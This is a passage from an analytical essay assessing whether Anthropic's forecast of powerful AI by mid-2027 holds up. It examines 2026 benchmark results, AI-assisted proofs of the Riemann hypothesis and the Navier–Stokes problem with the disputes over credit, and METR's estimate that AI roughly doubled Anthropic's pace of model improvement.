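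A model that wrote a correct repair for every problem could therefore score well below 100%. A score far above 84% would suggest that a model had memorized answers or happened to write the exact solutions that faulty tests accept. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) now rates the benchmark "Flawed". Later gains on it are weak evidence of progress, but earlier ones, made when models still failed many sound problems, remain informative.

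ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into small, game-like environments without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that this was its widest lead on any test.

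GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare all models. The Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% on the same day using a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of earlier steps. The harness alone accounts for the difference of 37 percentage points. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher score also matters for Anthropic's forecast because a company with powerful AI could use any harness it liked. However, the harness would have to help as much with a biology project as it does with a game.

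Other tests stayed difficult for only a little longer. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored under 10% and Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, according to IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型*.

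A low benchmark score today is a common but poor reason to think that AI will still lack the skill in the spring of 2027. In March 2026, a sceptic of the forecast could have cited a score of 0.5% on a test that people find easy as evidence that AI lacked some basic ability to learn new rules, but these results had made that argument out of date by September. Models will probably pass the benchmarks they now fail within months rather than years.

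But near-perfect scores don't show that AI has the broad ability that Anthropic forecasts. Developers can train models extensively on tasks like those in a benchmark, and the skills may not carry over even to a closely related test. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original test in its series, which consists of visual puzzles, but 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3.

The gap is just as clear in Epoch AI's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from that work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. The test covers only one employer, whose staff set the standard, but they do remote analytical work, where AI should be strongest after programming.

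### Computer use, long projects and learning on the job

Amodei's definition requires powerful AI to use a computer more skilfully than the most capable people. OSWorld tests how well models operate ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on version 2.1 of the test, according to TecAdmin. Even Haiku 5.5 scored 74%, compared with 48.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month*. These scores suggest that models have improved a good deal at screen work since January, when METR reported that they were weak at it.

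However, these scores don't show that Fable 5.2 finishes nine jobs in ten, because neither TecAdmin nor The Indian Express specifies which kind of score it reports for OSWorld 2.1. According to Vellum, the previous version, OSWorld 2.0, can be scored by counting only fully completed tasks or by giving partial credit. An agent that gets nine of the ten steps right in every task would score 90% with partial credit and zero on full completion. An employer would care mainly about full completion, since someone has to find and fix the missing step.

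Results on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, are less impressive. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra with 41.4%. These scores come from Anthropic's comparison, and Anthropic had no reason to understate Claude's result. The best models still lose almost half the available marks on routine office processes, which are far less demanding than the work of a Nobel Prize winner.

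Few benchmarks include tasks that take days, so most of the evidence on long projects comes from demonstrations. In the most impressive one, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 other agents for eight days while they wrote, tested and reviewed code. The operating system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and installer. The project fits Amodei's definition of powerful AI in both difficulty and length, and it comes closer than anything so far to many copies collaborating on one goal.

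The demonstration is weaker evidence for other kinds of work, because programmers have written about operating systems for decades and agents can check many of the parts by running them. If 1,000 agents worked throughout, they worked about 192,000 hours in total, roughly a century of full-time work for one person, so the project doesn't show that the model works efficiently. Anthropic also chose which project to publicise, and one success doesn't show how many such projects fail.

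Expert users still notice poor judgement. In a safety exercise, biologists used Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult projects, and most said that without it they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed. But Anthropic's account of the exercise, which Zvi quotes, also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how original a minor variation on existing work is. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning it is brilliant at some things and poor at others. That description may be fair, but jagged AGI is less than Anthropic forecast.

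Learning on the job is the hardest of these abilities to test. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest, but it measures what an agent learns within one short game, while an employee learns from mistakes over months. Fable 5.2's built-in knowledge ends in June 2026, and using the model does not change it. Anything it learns about an employer has to go into notes or into its context window, the text it can consider at once, which holds a million tokens (short pieces of text). Good notes might be enough, and OpenAI's researchers already find agents very helpful with the company's own systems. A proper test would keep a model in the same job for months and check whether it improves, and a model released in November has not been available long enough for that.

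## Can AI do science at the level of a Nobel Prize winner?

Anthropic's forecast requires AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Most benchmarks can't test this, because their questions have known answers, and scientists win Nobel Prizes for discovering what nobody knew. In mathematics, AI helped make discoveries in 2026 that would have been the high point of a mathematician's career. In the experimental sciences, the most prominent claim was of a much smaller discovery, and another research group objected to the claim.

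### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes seem to occur irregularly, but a formula from the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts roughly how many there are below any given number. For one million, it predicts about 78,627 primes, 129 more than the actual 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

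In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked these errors to the zeta function, which begins as an endless sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a definite value only if the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of exactly 1/2.

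Each of these points adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave grows roughly like x raised to the power of the point's real part. If every real part is 1/2, the error can't grow much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is one million. A single point with a real part of 0.9 would eventually cause far larger errors. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that a proof has no immediate practical use but confirms many results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis.

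Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had used an internal version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He said the method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Three months earlier, Anthropic had said it was working on the problem with Claude but did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

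Many reports said the proof was 250,000 pages long. Alpöge later said this figure was a joke he hadn't expected anyone to take literally, according to Business Standard. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still repeated it in December. The 17 million lines of code are real, though he admitted that they are "full of garbage".

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

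Alpöge says he chose the approach and Claude made the decisive advances within it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous statement in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind.

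A longer chain strengthens one part of the argument but adds errors in another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of X. At about that length, the gains and the errors balance, which gives the square-root limit on errors that the hypothesis requires. The suggestion was therefore central to the proof, although it answered a question that came from Alpöge's idea.

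Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, might make no sense. His note is almost the only evidence of who did what, and Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The article reports that many mathematicians see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone.

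That description only partly fits the forecast, which is for AI that works alone for days or weeks. Claude had an exceptional partner who had wanted to solve this problem since his student days, and a less able mathematician might never have started from Stepanov's proof. But if Claude did outpace him on the hardest steps, it was already doing some of the work of a great mathematician better than a very good one could.

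### How the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs, accepting a step only if it follows logically from basic axioms. Using one program to check another's work isn't circular here because the two are very different kinds of software, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Claude is statistical and can make plausible mistakes, while the kernel applies fixed rules literally. But the kernel doesn't check whether a statement labeled "Riemann hypothesis" really is the Riemann hypothesis, so a person could prove an easier statement and give it the famous name.

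On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of formal mathematics. Their confidence rests on four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file.
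3. The code proves the correct statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs, based on standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. They ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected the result.

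Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had undetected bugs. That is very unlikely, so the hypothesis is almost certainly true. The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis, not the generalised one.

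### What remains open about the proof

Nobody yet fully understands why the proof works. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein has written guides to both versions, and Alpöge says he plans to write up the argument properly. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, compared the work to strip-mining and said, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express.

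The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects the path to rigorous human understanding to be arduous. The prize rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, because the rules date from before AI could do such work, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's decision can't help settle the forecast, because even if a journal published a readable proof tomorrow, the two years would end long after Anthropic's date.

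A second proof may also affect how much credit AI deserves. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He released it on the day of the announcement, and he says it is incomplete and has gaps. If someone repairs them, people working without AI will have reached the result at about the same time. AI would then have matched the best human mathematicians on this problem without clearly surpassing them. The version Anthropic gave the government requires only that AI match them.

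### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had claimed a solution to another Millennium Prize Problem, apparently with much less human guidance. This problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. It is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's resistance to motion, tends to even out irregularities, but for about 90 years nobody could establish whether it always does so strongly enough to prevent a singularity.

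OpenAI says smoothness can fail. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The core shrinks and spins ever faster while the total energy stays finite. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but cancel exactly, so the outside force remains smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI says it has proved the two in which smoothness fails. The equations treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules, so the result doesn't mean that real water can reach infinite speed.

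The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium Prize Problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of them had been solved. The number of agents grew from about 100 to as many as 10,000, and they found the Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours. Writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The Navier–Stokes work alone used about 130 billion output tokens and cost millions of dollars. If 10,000 agents had worked for all 88 hours, they would have spent 880,000 hours on it, about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

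The same effort did not prove the Riemann hypothesis or solve P versus NP, a central problem in computer science. One success in six is still astonishing, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company hadn't expected any. But the five failures suggest that even enormous numbers of agents cannot yet solve every problem a company gives them.

OpenAI's proof is less well established than Alpöge's. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in it, and Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) calls the problem "apparently" settled. In early December, however, the Israeli newspaper Globes, citing the BBC, reported that researchers still had less confidence in it than in the Riemann proof. One reason was the claim that OpenAI had relied on other people's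 work more than it admitted. That claim affects how strong the proof is as evidence of AI's abilities, but not whether the proof is valid.

### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on closely related problems for nearly a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and their Codex sessions contained drafts of the project. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about their work. He asked whether the company had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer. He says he is not making an accusation.

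OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI also credited the pair with being first to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* reports that OpenAI said the pair solved it without using OpenAI's products, which seems inconsistent with Buckmaster's account. Buckmaster also alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

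The agents could build on published human work too. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) credits the success to a research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules allow part of a prize to go to people whose earlier insights were crucial. Scientists have always built on earlier work, so this alone doesn't count against AI. Access to unpublished drafts would be more serious, because the agents might then have been completing a solution that two experts had already mostly outlined. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

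On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster presented a Navier–Stokes result that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. So the year's most impressive results came either from experts who guided AI or from agents in a field where experts had recently made great progress. Neither case shows AI picking an unpromising problem and finding its own way to solve it.

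### Chosen triumphs and fixed lists of problems

Several other results came before these two. The table combines a timeline published by Lean with the accounts in Understanding AI and IBTimes Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Result | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| April | A new proof about off-diagonal Ramsey numbers | OpenAI |
| May | Proofs of nine problems posed by Paul Erdős | Google DeepMind |
| May | The Erdős unit distance conjecture | OpenAI |
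| July | The Jacobian conjecture, announced by Alpöge | Anthropic |
| September | Navier–Stokes | OpenAI |
| October | 706 results, released together | OpenAI |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic |

The list shows how quickly AI progressed to more famous problems. In May, Understanding AI considered it a first that a language model had resolved a "somewhat famous" problem, and exactly six months later AI resolved the most famous one on the list. But the list can't show how likely AI is to solve a given problem, as a fixed set of problems can, because companies announce successes and seldom publish the number of failures.

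On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard problems with known answers, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 and later solved the one problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the set too easy to be useful. But on a set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Erdős, AI solved only 2 (3%) within a fixed budget.

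Both results can be true of the same generation of models. Existing methods can solve a problem with a known answer, but they may not be enough for an open one. The budget matters too, since OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes. AI can therefore sometimes do mathematics at the very highest level, but it can't do so dependably at an ordinary price, and neither can any human mathematician. Someone who solved 3% of the open problems they were given would have a distinguished career, so the low score is poor evidence that AI falls short of the Nobel standard in mathematics.

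### The enzyme discovery and the experimental sciences

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) then reported that a group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

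The objection resembles Buckmaster's but is harder to resolve. Anyone can run a Lean file to confirm that a proof is valid, so the Navier–Stokes dispute is mostly about credit. The enzyme dispute is about whether Claude discovered anything that its users had not already told it. If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude may have done useful analysis for people who already knew what they were looking at. Even Anthropic says only that Claude "helped", which is much less than choosing a question, designing the experiments and explaining the results.

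No AI result from 2026 in physics, chemistry or medicine stands out as much as the two mathematical proofs. The closest evidence for biology is the safety exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which the model was a very capable assistant to biologists but kept making errors of judgement. The exercise tested only plans, and nobody knows how many would have worked in a laboratory.

Part of this gap exists because results in biology take longer to produce and check than mathematical proofs. Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann proof for about six weeks, and volunteers verified it in a day. In six weeks a biologist might complete one round of an experiment, and other laboratories would need months to repeat it. A model that reached Nobel level in biology in November 2026 could easily have no confirmed results yet. Greenblatt's test for science covers only work that people can do remotely, so AI could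 pass it without having cured a disease. But outsiders would have to judge the AI's plans and analyses before experiments have tested them, and that kind of expert opinion is the slowest to collect and the easiest to dispute.

### Is mathematics a special case?

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the work and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Agents can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail, and companies can train models on problems that the checker scores. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean lets researchers trust proofs that AI has written. Without Lean, 17 million lines would have been worth very little, because the system that wrote them makes mistakes.

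On this view, the proofs came from searching on an enormous scale in a field where searching is easy. The untidy code fits this view, since Anthropic's team found that over 99% of it was unnecessary. So does agents' weakness on tasks that require judgement. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng went further and compared the Riemann proof to inventing a helicopter that flies to the top of Everest, which would be a great feat of engineering but not mountaineering.

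The opposite view is that nobody could find such a proof by search alone. A checker only rejects wrong steps, and the number of possible arguments grows so fast with length that even 10,000 agents could try only a tiny fraction of them, so finding a proof also takes judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing. Tao said in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Alpöge's proof draws on a very wide range of modern number theory, and finding which parts of it fit together looks very much like what people mean by scientific insight.

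Bridson leans towards the second view. According to Globes, he told the BBC that mathematics is an early warning for science as a whole, and that breakthroughs researchers thought were decades away may come much sooner. Understanding AI says that AI's mathematical ability may extend widely, or that AI may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, and it doesn't choose between the two.

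The two views are compatible. The models must be reasoning well to find promising ideas, and easy checking lets them succeed even if most of their ideas are bad. A mathematician whose ideas are wrong 99 times in 100 could still prove the Riemann hypothesis if each idea took a minute to test, but a biologist with the same record might use up a career's funding before finding one that works. Biology therefore demands a much higher proportion of good ideas, so the same model could be at Nobel level in mathematics and well below it in biology.

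If this is right, AI should advance next in fields where calculation or simulation can test most ideas, such as theoretical physics, parts of computer science and some areas of chemistry. Medicine and most of biology should come later. Better judgement about which experiments to run would remove this delay, but the mathematical results provide little evidence of how good AI's judgement is.

### How many disciplines so far?

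AI has now proved previously unsolved theorems at the highest level, though an expert guided it in the most famous case. In programming, AI can complete huge projects if the results are easy to check. In biology, the evidence shows that AI is a strong assistant, and there is no known comparable achievement in writing. AI has therefore reached the level of a Nobel Prize winner in one discipline, perhaps two, and would have to reach it in several more within about six months to qualify as "most".

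Recent forecasts about mathematics are a reason not to rule that out. In October 2026 Tao guessed that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, and the proof came about a month later. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year. If experts can misjudge their own field this badly, the lack of a great AI discovery in chemistry as of December 2026 is only moderate evidence that there won't be one by June 2027. However, mathematics has the fastest feedback of any discipline, and a similar surprise in another science would have to come with slower feedback.

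In May 2026, Clark made the more modest prediction that AI would help make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize within twelve months. That deadline is shortly before the latest date that fits Anthropic's forecast. If "worthy" means of equal importance, AI's work on the Riemann hypothesis arguably fulfilled the prediction in six months. If it means a discovery in a field with a Nobel Prize, the most prominent candidate is the enzyme system, but nothing yet suggests that it is important enough.

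The prediction could well come true without bringing powerful AI much closer, because it requires only that AI help with a discovery. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. AlphaFold was indispensable to that discovery but could do almost nothing else. Better evidence that powerful AI will arrive by Anthropic's date would be a general model that chose an important question in an experimental science, planned the work with little guidance, and produced a result that independent laboratories confirmed.

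## Is AI speeding up its own development enough?

If AI keeps improving at its ordinary pace, powerful AI will almost certainly arrive after June 2027. Anthropic's forecast can come true only if progress speeds up a great deal, most plausibly because AI takes over more of AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This estimate is the best evidence so far for Anthropic's date. But twice the old pace is too slow unless the pace keeps rising, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence supporting the estimate from the public report.

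### Faster engineers and faster progress

AI progress usually speeds up much less than engineering does, though the two speed-ups are easily confused. Suppose a research project takes ten working days. Engineers spend five of them writing and fixing code, a researcher spends one deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and everyone spends the other four waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. If AI makes the engineers ten times faster, their five days shrink to half a day. The project then takes 5.5 days, so research is about 1.8 times faster. But some AI progress comes from larger training runs, not research. If research accounts for 60% of progress and the rest continues at its old pace, AI improves about 1.5 times faster overall.

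A company can get results sooner by running more experiments at once or testing ideas on smaller models, but more experiments need more computing power, and small models don't always behave like large ones. Because of these limits, Greenblatt thought even a tenfold engineering speed-up would make AI progress only about 70% faster. According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

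Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, does the calculation in reverse. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work if overall progress has doubled. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the gain, and researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

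Cotra's final estimate, which she calls very uncertain, is a speedup of about ten times, because researchers who work faster use up the easiest ideas sooner, and the remaining ideas take more effort. At that speed, each researcher would do ten days of work in one day. This is a much bigger gain than having ten times as many researchers, since large teams waste effort on coordination.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

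In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined that possibility inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training efficiency, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.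 Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

In exchange for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's original report of about 100 pages before publication. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the removed material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

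Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His reason is credible, but because of the redactions, outsiders can examine only the weaker part of METR's case. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

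### How METR arrived at about twofold

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR plotted each Anthropic model's AECI score by date. For unreleased models, it could use the day most Anthropic employees gained access. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

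The 1.9 figure measures growth in the index from all causes. METR concluded more broadly that Anthropic improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR based this judgement partly on the evidence Anthropic removed. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed with it.

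Including three unreleased models changes the result substantially. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Model 4 makes that reading much harder to defend, because it came several months after the jump and scored well above the earlier models.

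However, a smaller acceleration would also fit the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well. The slope of the line depends on a few models because there is only about a year of data since the pace changed.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the index, 1.5 to 2.8, understates the real uncertainty because it covers possible errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or method. Under METR's alternative assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

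METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's early models may have been better than their scores suggest, in which case the acceleration is partly an illusion. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case its own data are the better guide. The best public score from any company kept rising at about 15 or 16 points a year in 2026, while Anthropic's index now rises by about 29, by dprkay's reading of the chart. If that pace is real and lasts, Anthropic's public models should soon score clearly above the industry's trend, which anyone could check.

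Benchmarks are also an imperfect measure of progress. METR warns that the index consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers, so it could exaggerate improvement in other work. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a new research direction. The index could therefore rise twice as fast while models' ability to make those decisions improved at its old pace. METR also says the index could understate progress, because some growth rates seem to have increased again recently and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than models' practical effects.

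### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It ruled out the most obvious other cause, a faster increase in Anthropic's computing power for training. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says they can't explain why it has lasted. The detailed reasoning behind the 80% is among the material Anthropic removed.

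Interviews suggest that AI played a large role in the speed-up, but they don't measure it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these votes as very weak evidence. Higher productivity also may not speed up research by the same amount, because an engineer who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait three days for the result.

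The timing doesn't fit METR's explanation well. Anthropic reports that code output per engineer began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. But the pace of progress changed in October 2025, before most of that faster rise. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI now accounts for 80%, those causes must have faded at about the time AI's contribution grew, leaving the total pace much the same. That is possible, but it would be a convenient coincidence.

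In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects a simpler explanation, that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and nobody attributed this to help from AI agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate in 2024 but began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and the change shows up in public data as well as in METR's.

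This argument weakens Rodriguez's point about lasting effects, because OpenAI's faster pace has lasted two years even though AI agents didn't start it. It also explains why Anthropic could double its pace while the industry's best models improved steadily. METR saw private evidence against rival explanations, so its judgement deserves weight. But the public data fit both accounts, and the forecast depends heavily on which is right. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic at roughly its current pace, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve.

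Computing power could also explain part of the acceleration, even though METR ruled out faster growth in training. Companies also use chips to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for testing their ideas. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

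software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

To double the pace of software progress, labour has to become about 3.5 times as productive if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as productive if computing power also doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. But he infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, so his argument shows that 80% may be too high without establishing the right figure. AI would still have made the extra experiments worthwhile. But if each gain in labour productivity needs a matching increase in chips, AI can't keep speeding up research on its own.

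### Why the published estimates changed within weeks

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for what it calls dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, AI reaches the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Because an expectation is enough, Anthropic can declare the threshold met before any model has produced that pace.

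| Date in 2026 | Document | Statement about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of that report | Central estimate just below 2x |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7x |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9x on the index, about 2x overall |
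| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain |
| 10 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

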